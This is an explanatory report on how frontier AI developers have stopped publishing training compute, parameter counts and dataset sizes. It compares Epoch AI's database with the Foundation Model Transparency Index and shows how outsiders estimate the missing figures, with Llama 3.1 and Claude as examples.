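# Declining disclosure of training compute, parameters and data for frontier AI models

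## Compute, parameters and data, and how often Epoch AI's database finds them published

In 2020, developers of leading language models normally published each model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Since about 2022, a growing share of developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have withheld these figures. Forecasters want them to help distinguish progress that comes from more computation from progress that comes from better methods. Regulators want them because several laws place duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. Much of what outsiders know about the decline comes from a single database maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, so the strength of the finding depends heavily on how Epoch AI builds it.

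### The three quantities and the rule that links them

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training sets, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Dataset size is the amount of training data, which developers of language models usually count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation on decimal numbers. The notation 1e23 FLOP means 10 to the power 23 operations.

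For a standard language model the three figures depend on one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, gives the common rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model, called the forward pass, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes roughly four more. If the developer goes through the data several times, the tokens count again each time. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters on any given token, and only that part counts in the formula.

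GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a 2020 paper, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying six by 175 billion by 300 billion gives 3.15e23 FLOP, almost exactly the total in OpenAI's paper. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 8.4e23 FLOP. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate from the chip-hours Meta reported, which is 7.7e23, or about 8% lower.

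If a developer publishes any two of training compute, parameter count and token count, readers can roughly work out the third. A company that wants to keep its training compute private therefore has to withhold its parameter count or its token count as well, and to be safe, both.

### GPT-3 to GPT-4, PaLM to PaLM 2

Two pairs of releases, each from a single company, show the change most plainly.

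| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 3.15e23 FLOP |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | about 2.5e24 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| PaLM 2 | Google, May 2023 | withheld | withheld | withheld |

In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data because of the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, without explaining how much each reason mattered. It planned to share more technical detail with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. In its PaLM 2 report, Google described size and training compute only by comparison, stating that the largest version was significantly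 smaller than the largest PaLM but took more compute to train.

PaLM and PaLM 2 came out thirteen months apart, so Google's change came between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. OpenAI's is harder to date. It said openly with GPT-4 that it was no longer publishing the full set of compute, parameters and data, but it had already stopped a few months earlier. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Misinformation by Omission* that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it revealed very little about the training of the underlying model, or even its final size. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, also judge GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT, less transparent to researchers than GPT-3. OpenAI scattered its documentation of GPT-3.5 across alignment studies, product announcements and model pages, with no main technical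 paper. A news report in The Decoder, *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, calls GPT-4 the first OpenAI model without a disclosed parameter count, which seems slightly too late.

### What Epoch AI's database records

Two companies are not an industry, and for the wider picture nearly everyone turns to Epoch AI. Its public database covers more than 3,700 machine-learning models going back to 1950. The bar for entry is low: someone must have trained the model, and reliable documentation of it must exist. Within that large collection Epoch AI marks a smaller group as notable, 1,128 models at the latest count. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, another page of the documentation, a model is notable if it meets any one of these tests:

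- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance on a par with these, or a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that the model is just as notable.

Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released, and 138 models have this label. Nobody can rank a model whose compute is unknown, so models from more secretive developers are less likely to count as frontier. A disclosure rate for Epoch AI's frontier models would therefore overstate disclosure among the most capable systems.

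For each model, Epoch AI tries to record the parameter count, dataset size and training compute, along with details such as the hardware and the length of the training run. If the developer published a number, Epoch AI copies it. Otherwise, its staff estimate the number from indirect evidence, with a margin of error that ranges from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 30, or leave the field blank if there is too little evidence. A separate column records how Epoch AI arrived at each compute figure, and free-text notes give the reasoning.

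Epoch AI reports that, of the 3,731 models in its database, 2,377 (64%) have a parameter count and 1,429 (38%) have a training compute figure. These percentages are not disclosure rates, because both totals mix published figures with estimates. The share of models whose developers published their compute must be lower than 38%, but the documentation does not give the difference. The percentages also cover seven decades of models, most of which are not notable.

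Epoch AI's charts alone do not reveal the decline in disclosure. Epoch AI explains that its interactive explorer plots only models for which it has a value to show, so a model with a blank field is left out without a visible gap.

### The missing yearly series

The most useful measure would be the yearly share of models with published figures for each of the three quantities, but nobody appears to have published such a series for training compute or dataset size. The compute series would not be hard to produce, because anyone can download Epoch AI's file, and its column on estimation methods should make it possible to separate reported figures from the rest. Parameters and data would take more work, because the documentation describes no equivalent column for them and someone would have to go through the notes. A series for dataset size would also have to account for a change of units, since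 Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older version of the documentation, counted language data in words, while analysts now use tokens.

At least one yearly series tracks the disclosure of parameter counts, though for a different population of models. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) plots the fraction of new foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks) whose developers give an explicit parameter count, and does the same for training time and hardware. It covers more than 180 releases in 2023, so it reaches well beyond the leading companies. Overall, it concludes that documentation gets worse as new models arrive faster, although the use of model cards, the standard summary sheets that developers attach to a release, briefly recovered in 2023.

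In place of a full series, three publications have drawn partial counts from Epoch AI's data.

The newest source is *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, December 2026), an article Bachler wrote with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina for Our World in Data. It charts the training compute of notable models since 1950. Most of the figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and only a few come from the companies. Ritchie (2026) reports in a companion piece, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, that about half of the notable models are missing from the chart because researchers cannot estimate their compute, and that the missing ones are mostly frontier models. None of the leading models in Ritchie's timeline has a compute figure from the company that made it, and almost all of those from the past year have no estimate either.

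Luccioni and colleagues counted 754 notable models from 2010 to the first quarter of 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecasting paper that used the same database at about the same time, found about 450 notable models from 2010 to 2024 with a compute value of any kind. Together, these counts suggest that around 60% of notable models had a compute value in early 2025, compared with about 50% at the end of 2026. This is weak evidence of the expected fall, because the snapshots and periods do not match exactly.

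Of the three analyses, only *Misinformation by Omission* follows disclosure over time, though it measures disclosure of environmental impact rather than of compute, parameters and data. Luccioni and colleagues sorted the 754 models into three classes. "Direct disclosure" means that the developer reported energy use or greenhouse gas emissions. "Indirect disclosure" means that the developer released either training compute data or the model's weights (its parameters), so that outsiders could estimate the impact. Everything else is "no disclosure". From 2010 to 2018, no models had direct disclosure and only 17% had indirect disclosure. Disclosure increased from 2019 to 2022, with direct disclosure peaking at 10% of notable models in 2022. It then declined, and by the first quarter of 2025 most notable models were again in the "no disclosure" class.

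The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey of AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. On compute, it notes that its comparison of American and Chinese models cannot be fully substantiated for recent years because American developers have not directly reported the figures.

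### One source or several

Our World in Data, Luccioni and colleagues, and Stanford HAI all start from Epoch AI's list of notable models (Stanford HAI used a snapshot from 12 February 2026), so their agreement should not be counted as three independent confirmations. If the list over-represents secretive developers, all three have the same error.

Some claims about disclosure depend less than others on Epoch AI's database. Anyone can check Google's documents to confirm that the company published no parameter count for PaLM 2. Readers can also check without the database that no leading model has a company-reported compute figure, at least once they have settled which models are leading. Percentages such as "half of notable models" are less independent of the database because they depend on the definition of notable.

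Luccioni and colleagues also examined the 20 models with the most traffic in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many language models. One had direct environmental disclosure, three had indirect disclosure, and the other 16 had none. Models with no disclosure processed 84% of the tokens. On training data, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked downloads of open models, whose weights anyone can obtain. Models whose developers disclosed their training data accounted for over 79% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025, a large drop among the developers one would expect to be most forthcoming. However, these figures reflect disclosure of what the data were as well as how much there was, and a few very popular models can shift them because they count downloads. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose,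 ranks training data and training compute among the most opaque topics.

### Did the decline begin in 2022?

The evidence suggests that disclosure for the largest commercial language models fell between late 2022 and the spring of 2023. PaLM's release in April 2022 included full figures, but the later releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did not. Direct environmental disclosure peaked in 2022, which is consistent with this timing.

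Other kinds of openness declined earlier. Companies seem to have begun restricting access to their models two or three years before they began withholding the figures describing them. *Emergent evaluation hubs* reports that three-quarters of foundation models released in 2019 had permissive licences and downloadable weights. That share fell sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has since recovered to no more than about half. In Stanford HAI's count, about as many notable models had open training code as unreleased code in 2020, but by 2023 most came without it. GPT-3 fits this order, since OpenAI published its figures in full but did not release the weights.

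Publishing compute figures seems to have been a custom of around 2019 to 2022 rather than a long tradition. The 17% that Luccioni and colleagues found for 2010 to 2018 is low. They attribute this to the small scale of training at the time, when reporting resource use was not yet common practice, and add that many papers did give related details such as the amount of training data. A researcher who wanted a model's compute therefore often had to calculate it, but the paper frequently gave some of the numbers needed.

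Some companies continued to disclose training details. Meta documented Llama 2 so thoroughly in July 2023 that Epoch AI uses it as the worked example for its database. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed the chip type and training time for its V3 and R1 models, according to Luccioni and colleagues. Both companies let anyone download these models' weights.

### What can distort the trend

Epoch AI's definitions have changed. The older *Epoch Database Guide* set the citation test at 1,000 and had no test for training cost. The *Inclusion* page sets it at 5,000 and includes a $1 million cost test, though Epoch AI's list of frequently asked questions still gives 1,000 citations. "Frontier" meant the top ten models by compute in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), as the page stood in June 2026, and now means the top five. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the documentation was expanded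 in July 2025 from notable models to everything in the database. At least two of these changes would lower measured disclosure. A higher citation threshold removes academic papers, whose authors tend to describe their methods, and a cost test adds expensive commercial products, whose developers often don't. A comparison of downloads from 2023 and 2026 could therefore show a decline even if no developer had changed what it disclosed.

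The changing mix of developers is probably the bigger worry. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. A decade earlier, universities had a much larger share. Academics are expected to publish papers, and reviewers would object to a paper that omitted model size. As companies took over the list, average disclosure would have fallen even if every company and university had behaved as before. The list is also concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI had 19 of the 2025 models and Google 12, so the policies of two companies affect about a third of the sample. The two pairs in the table above are therefore stronger evidence than their number suggests, because they hold the developer constant and the figures still disappear in both.

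Epoch AI adds prominent models to its database within days or weeks, but the evidence for an estimate can take longer to surface. Its figure for GPT-4, for instance, rests on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of training. Similar reporting may fill some of the blanks that Ritchie found for the past year, but company-reported figures will still be missing unless the companies publish them.

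Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, even if its developer doesn't publish the number. This must be part of the reason why Epoch AI's parameter column is so much fuller than its compute column, since calculating compute also requires the number of training tokens. Luccioni and colleagues count released weights as "indirect disclosure", so a model can fall into that class even if its developer says nothing about how it was trained. A growing number of open-weight models can therefore keep the average level of disclosure up while developers of the most capable closed models stop disclosing this information.

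The same split makes trends in model size hard to judge. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth because the largest developers have stopped reporting theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* argued that an earlier group of models had shrunk. It estimated that GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion, which would probably make them about a tenth the size of GPT-4. The two claims concern partly different years and could both be right, and OpenAI and Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing their models' parameter counts.

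## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures, and how its findings compare

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The team collects its own evidence, much of it directly from the companies, so the Index can be used to check the decline in disclosure without relying on Epoch AI's list of notable models. But it covers far more than training compute, parameters and data, and a company's total score is a poor indicator of whether it publishes those three.

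### How the scoring works

A company's score is the number of yes-or-no indicators it satisfies, out of 100. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third round, 34 indicators cover how the company built the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. The indicators apply to one flagship model per company, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5. All indicators count equally, so publishing the training compute earns one point, the same as publishing the terms of use.

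The team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 round. Seven filled in the questionnaire themselves: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six more (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team filled in the questionnaire from the companies' public documents, which it searched with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each answer independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

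Companies can contest their scores. Each received a draft and had a week to respond, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. This raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. The final average was about 41, so a gain of that size suggests that the Index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering. Reports that companies wrote themselves also scored about twice as high as those the team wrote, although companies that decline to take part may just be more secretive. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the team's sample answers. The team discloses that its home institutions at Stanford have partnerships with Google and IBM, and says that these did not affect the scoring.

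### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025 (the team's publications give the 2025 score as either 40 or 41). No 2026 round seems to have come out by early December 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is dated 2026 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but it reports the 2025 round.

Much of the 2024 peak came from a change of method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the 100 indicators of the first round, but the team asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what they had already published. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several revealed their training compute for the first time. The team's request therefore increased compute disclosure at some companies in 2024, when the largest developers had already stopped disclosing it.

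Much of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The individual scores allow a rough breakdown:

- Five companies from the 2024 round dropped out. The nine that remained had averaged about 55, so this accounts for roughly 3 points.
- Those nine companies then fell to an average of about 49, which accounts for roughly 6 points.
- Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall average down by the remaining 8 or 9 points.

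Only the 6 points in the middle could reflect companies becoming less open, and they also reflect new questions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine were unchanged. The team made several stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Some indicators became easier, since companies now need to name only their five largest data sources in each category. Individual companies' scores also moved substantially in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven lost points, with the largest losses at Mistral (37) and Meta (29).

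These causes are hard to separate in Mistral's case. In 2024, Mistral submitted its own report on a model with downloadable weights. In 2025, the Index team wrote the report, and Mistral's flagship was a closed model. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, and it received no points for disclosing how it built the model.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

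The clearest evidence that companies actually disclosed less comes from the nine unchanged indicators, which let the team compare a company's answers to the same question from year to year. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. These are individual examples, and the team did not calculate a like-for-like score.

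### Who publishes compute, size and data

Three of the 100 indicators directly concern the three quantities. One covers the compute used in the final training run, and another covers the size of the training data. Parameter count has no indicator of its own but is part of "basic model properties", which also covers the model's architecture, components, and types of input and output. The team does not list the companies that met the basic properties indicator, but the scores for its group imply that six did.

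| Company | 2025 score | Weights | Basic properties, including parameters | Data size | Final training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | open | yes | yes | yes |
| Writer | 72 | closed | yes | yes | yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | open | yes | no | no |
| Anthropic | 46 | closed | no | no | no |
| Google | 41 | closed | no | no | no |
| Amazon | 39 | closed | no | no | no |
| OpenAI | 35 | closed | no | no | no |
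| DeepSeek | 32 | open | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | 31 | open | yes | yes | no |
| Alibaba | 26 | open | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral | 18 | closed | no | no | no |
| Midjourney | 14 | closed | no | no | no |
| xAI | 14 | closed | no | no | no |

Six companies met the indicator that includes parameters, five met the one for data size and two met the one for compute. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, met none of the three. Yet Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all have higher total scores than DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which publish both the size of their models and the amount of training data. The four closed developers make up the difference mostly with points for areas such as usage policies and safety measures.

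Outsiders can also work out more about compute than the count of two suggests. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish parameter and token counts, so the rule of thumb from the previous section gives a fair estimate of the compute used in the main stage of training. Outsiders cannot make this estimate for the seven companies that met none of the three indicators.

#### AI21 Labs

AI21 Labs is the best-documented case of a company that published its training compute and then stopped. In 2024 it reported 6.00e23 FLOP for its Jurassic-2 model, along with the energy use and carbon emissions of training. It also reported 1.2 trillion training tokens, which Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) records as first disclosed through the Index. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its newer model, Jamba 1.6. For environmental impact, it instead referred to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes.

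AI21 Labs still lists parameter counts in its documentation, including 398 billion for Jamba Large 1.7, of which 94 billion are active for each token. The company has the third-highest score of 2025, up 41 points since 2023, even though it withdrew its compute and data figures.

#### Meta

Meta's score fell 29 points, from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. (One sentence in the paper gives the drop as 23 points, which is the drop since 2023.) Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the results, points out that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta had published reports for earlier generations, and the one for Llama 3.1 gave a pretraining compute of 3.8e25 FLOP. Meta earned no point for Llama 4's compute.

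Even so, most of the 29 points are unrelated to the three quantities. Meta lost 8 points on how it built the model, 13 on the model and its release, and 8 on use. It still met the indicators for basic properties and data size. The team also counts Meta's hardware answer as a step back. In 2024 Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, whereas for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and 7.38 million chip-hours but not the number of chips. The newer answer is arguably more useful for estimating training compute, because an estimate based on the number of chips also requires the length of the training run.

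### Google's reasons for withholding

Google gave the Index team more detailed reasons for its refusals than the other companies did. On compute, it argued that FLOP and parameter counts could give competitors an idea of its approach, especially when combined with details of the architecture and training data. It added that bad actors could use the same figures for reverse engineering, which might expose security vulnerabilities. In its view, these risks outweigh the benefit of publishing.

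The commercial argument is plausible. A competitor that knew roughly how much compute went into Gemini 2.5 could compare that with the model's performance to judge how efficient Google's training methods are. The figures also constrain one another, as the rule of thumb shows, so Google is right that several together reveal more than any one alone. The security argument is much weaker. Developers need to report compute to only one significant figure for the Index, and it is hard to see how a number like 5e25 would help anyone attack a model.

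Google said that detailed reporting on its training data could help attackers poison the data by planting material designed to corrupt a model trained on it. This is a reasonable concern about naming sources, since an attacker who knows which websites a company uses knows where to plant material, but it does not apply to the total amount of data. In its answers reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google cited poisoning when asked about sources and access, but its whole answer on data size was "We do not disclose this."

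Anthropic's explanation was shorter. For 27 indicators, it said that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. OpenAI had similarly cited competition as a reason for withholding details about GPT-4.

IBM and Writer show that a company can publish all three quantities and stay in business, but they have less to lose by publishing than the leading developers do. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million, far below what the leading developers spend. Google and OpenAI could learn nothing about how to train a frontier model from IBM's and Writer's compute figures. Meta is a better example of a company that disclosed despite competition. It was competing with Google when it reported the compute for Llama 3.1, which was about 15 times that of PaLM, the last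 large language model for which Google published full figures.

The Index team attributes the differences in scores to the kinds of customers each company serves. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that the team classes as consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney. The business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about the training data that most consumers lack.

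I expect company size to matter at least as much as selling to businesses, because Amazon met none of the three indicators. It sells to businesses, as the other three companies do, but it is also one of the largest companies in the Index. With only four companies, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. One company that declined to take part told the Index team that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for businesses focused on enterprise customers.

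### Open models: many token counts, few compute figures

A newer audit, *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), applied 24 of the Index's indicators to a very different set of 41 language-model releases from 17 model families. It covered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Of the 41 releases, 37 met the criterion for data size, but only OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Cerebras-GPT, from a chip company, met the one for final training compute.

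The 37 out of 41 covers only models that anyone can download, so it doesn't show that the industry as a whole is open about data. Of the 41 models, 27 have open weights, and the other 14 also come with training code and substantial information about the data. With few exceptions, a model also needed a technical report to qualify, which rules out releases such as Llama 4. The audit includes no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the 2025 Index, four of the five developers with open flagships met the data-size indicator, but of the eight with closed flagships, only Writer did. The two results are compatible because developers who release their weights and write a technical report usually say how many tokens they used, while developers of closed frontier models usually don't.

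The figure for compute is low partly because the criterion requires a developer to explain how it measured or estimated the compute as well as give the number. Llama 3.1 fails because Meta published its 3.8e25 FLOP without that explanation. The figure of two out of 41 includes only complete answers, so the number of developers who published some compute figure must be higher.

Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases within ten model families. The number of criteria met fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's releases fell from six criteria to three. Disclosure of data size declined much less than disclosure of the other criteria, and only Google's Gemma 3 lost that point after its predecessor had earned it. ChatGPT did the first round of coding and both authors checked it, but the second author saw the first's decisions, so there is no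 independent measure of the coding's reliability.

### What each instrument can detect

Epoch AI's database and the Index can produce opposite results for the same model. Epoch AI records whether a figure exists for a model, so under its rules Llama 3.1's 3.8e25 FLOP counts as reported. The same figure receives no credit under the Index's criterion, as Islam and Zaman applied it. Unlike Epoch AI, the Index team does not use outsiders' estimates in its scores. The Index also covers far fewer models, with one for each of 13 companies in 2025.

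The two sources agree on the most important point, that the leading closed developers do not publish training compute, parameter counts or dataset size. Their agreement adds some confidence because the Index team gathered its evidence separately and Google confirmed in writing that it withholds the figures. The team did, however, use Epoch AI's estimates for one related finding, that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the developers who disclose the least about it.

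Changes in Index scores are much less informative. The three indicators are worth three points out of 100, so a company could stop publishing all three figures and lose fewer points than Anthropic did between 2024 and 2025. A company can also gain points without publishing the figures. Amazon's score rose from 12 in 2023 to 39 in 2025, but the company still does not publish the compute, parameters or data size of its flagship model.

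## Estimating the missing figures, and what the errors do to forecasts

When a company withholds its training compute, outsiders can still estimate it from the details the company did publish, its models' test scores or its prices. These estimates are fairly good if one input is missing and poor if most are. In December 2026, Anthropic revealed just enough about its Claude models for one experienced outsider to cut his estimate to about a quarter of its previous value.

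### Epoch AI's methods and error margins

Epoch AI prefers to count operations, which for a standard language model means multiplying six by the parameters and the training tokens. If it lacks either count, it can work from the hardware instead:

compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the peak. For example, OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 125 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Assuming 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates that the training took 8.1e21 FLOP.

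If a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. This works only if the unknown model turns compute into capability about as efficiently as the known ones. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The estimate will still be too high if a company's methods are much more efficient than those behind the comparison models. Epoch AI also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because they were calculated by assuming that relationship.

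Epoch AI grades its confidence in each model's figures:

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | published figures, or a hardware estimate in which only utilisation is assumed |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | more ambiguity, such as unknown numerical precision |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | plausible ranges for unpublished hardware and training time, as for GPT-4 |

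A "speculative" estimate of 1e26 FLOP has a 90% interval from about 3e24 to 3e27, roughly a thousandfold range. Each model gets a single confidence grade, set by the least certain of its compute, parameter and dataset figures, so a model with a published parameter count can still have the lowest grade.

### Llama 3.1 405B with some of the figures hidden

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to test these methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of those two figures by six gives about 3.8e25 FLOP, the same as the total Meta reported.

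The hardware method gives a similar answer. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1e26 FLOP in that time. Meta put its utilisation at 38–43%, which reduces the estimate to between 4.2e25 and 4.7e25 FLOP, or 10–25% above the published total. The chip-hours probably include some work outside the main run, such as restarts after failures.

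If Meta had withheld some of these details, the estimates would have spread out as follows:

| What outsiders know | What they have to guess | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| parameters and tokens | nothing | 3.8e25 |
| chip-hours, chip type, precision | utilisation of 30–50% | 3.3e25 to 5.5e25 |
| chip-hours, chip type | utilisation, and whether Meta used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 3.3e25 to 1.1e26 |
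| 16,000 H100 chips, precision | utilisation, and a run of 30–100 days | 1.2e25 to 6.8e25 |
| parameters | 20–100 tokens per parameter | 2.0e25 to 9.8e25 |

Precision matters because an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The last row describes an open-weight model whose developer doesn't publish the amount of training data. The range of 20 to 100 tokens per parameter is a judgement about current practice, which changes. Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 and 29 for Llama 2 70B, while OpenAI used fewer than two for GPT-3. Applying GPT-3's ratio to Llama 3.1 would give 1.7e24 FLOP, about 22 times too low. As fewer companies publish token counts, outsiders have less to base this judgement on. For closed models, they usually have to guess several inputs, and the errors can multiply.

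### Anthropic's statement about Claude

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had used considerably less. He acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

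McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish later clarified on Twitter that the figures include the stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from how well it does.

Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of frontier models on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained Opus 4.x, its line of large models, with 3e26 FLOP. In his reply to backslashN, he takes the statement to mean that some Opus models used less than 1e26, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8. He changed his assumptions accordingly:

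| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Numerical precision in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Compute implied by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule | 3.0e26 FLOP | 7.3e25 FLOP |

Nesov had also used Anthropic's likely profit margins as evidence, since a smaller model costs less to run. To keep the margins plausible with a smaller model, he had to assume that Anthropic's chips achieve about 40% utilisation when serving customers, instead of 60–70%. His old assumptions had also fitted the price evidence. An estimate with this many unknowns can fit all the public evidence and still be wrong by a factor of four, because an error in one assumption can offset an error in another.

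An error of that size would fall outside Epoch AI's margin for a "confident" estimate but well within its margin for a "likely" one. Such an estimate is respectably accurate for a model whose developer had published none of the inputs.

If the statement is accurate, a typical Claude model of 2026 did not use 3e26 FLOP. But the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more than 1e26. Nesov thinks this is possible for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probable for Opus 5.5. backslashN goes too far in saying that Anthropic's frontier models mostly stayed below 1e26, because McCandlish was talking about most Claude models, only some of which advanced the frontier.

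Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, a technique called distillation. If so, the total for Opus would depend heavily on whether Anthropic counts any of the compute used to train Mythos, which the statement does not specify. The statement also does not justify lowering the estimates for OpenAI or Google by the same factor, because McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he cannot see their figures.

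The statement also led Nesov to lower the forecast for Anthropic's next large pretraining run from 6e27 FLOP to about 1.5e27. backslashN worries that proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters could miss dangerous models, which may soon need less compute than the monitors look for. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 needed 3e26 FLOP and the new methods of 2026 cut that to a third, an equally capable model would still need 1e26.

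### Separating compute from algorithmic progress

A new model can be better because its developer used more compute, because the developer had better methods, or both. Forecasters often express both gains in the same unit, the amount of extra compute that would have produced the same improvement with the old methods:

total gain = growth in compute × gain from better methods

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. With its 2025 methods, the company would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model. The total gain is therefore a factor of 10, the product of a factor of 3 from more compute and a factor of about 3.3 from better methods.

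Suppose outsiders know everything in this example except the compute used in 2026. The table shows how the answer changes with their estimate of that compute, and what would happen if compute then stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same yearly rate.

| Estimated compute, 2026 | Growth in compute | Gain from better methods | Further gain in two years with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
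| 1e25 FLOP | 1× | 10× | 100× |
| 3e25 FLOP | 3× | 3.3× | 11× |
| 9e25 FLOP | 9× | 1.1× | 1.2× |

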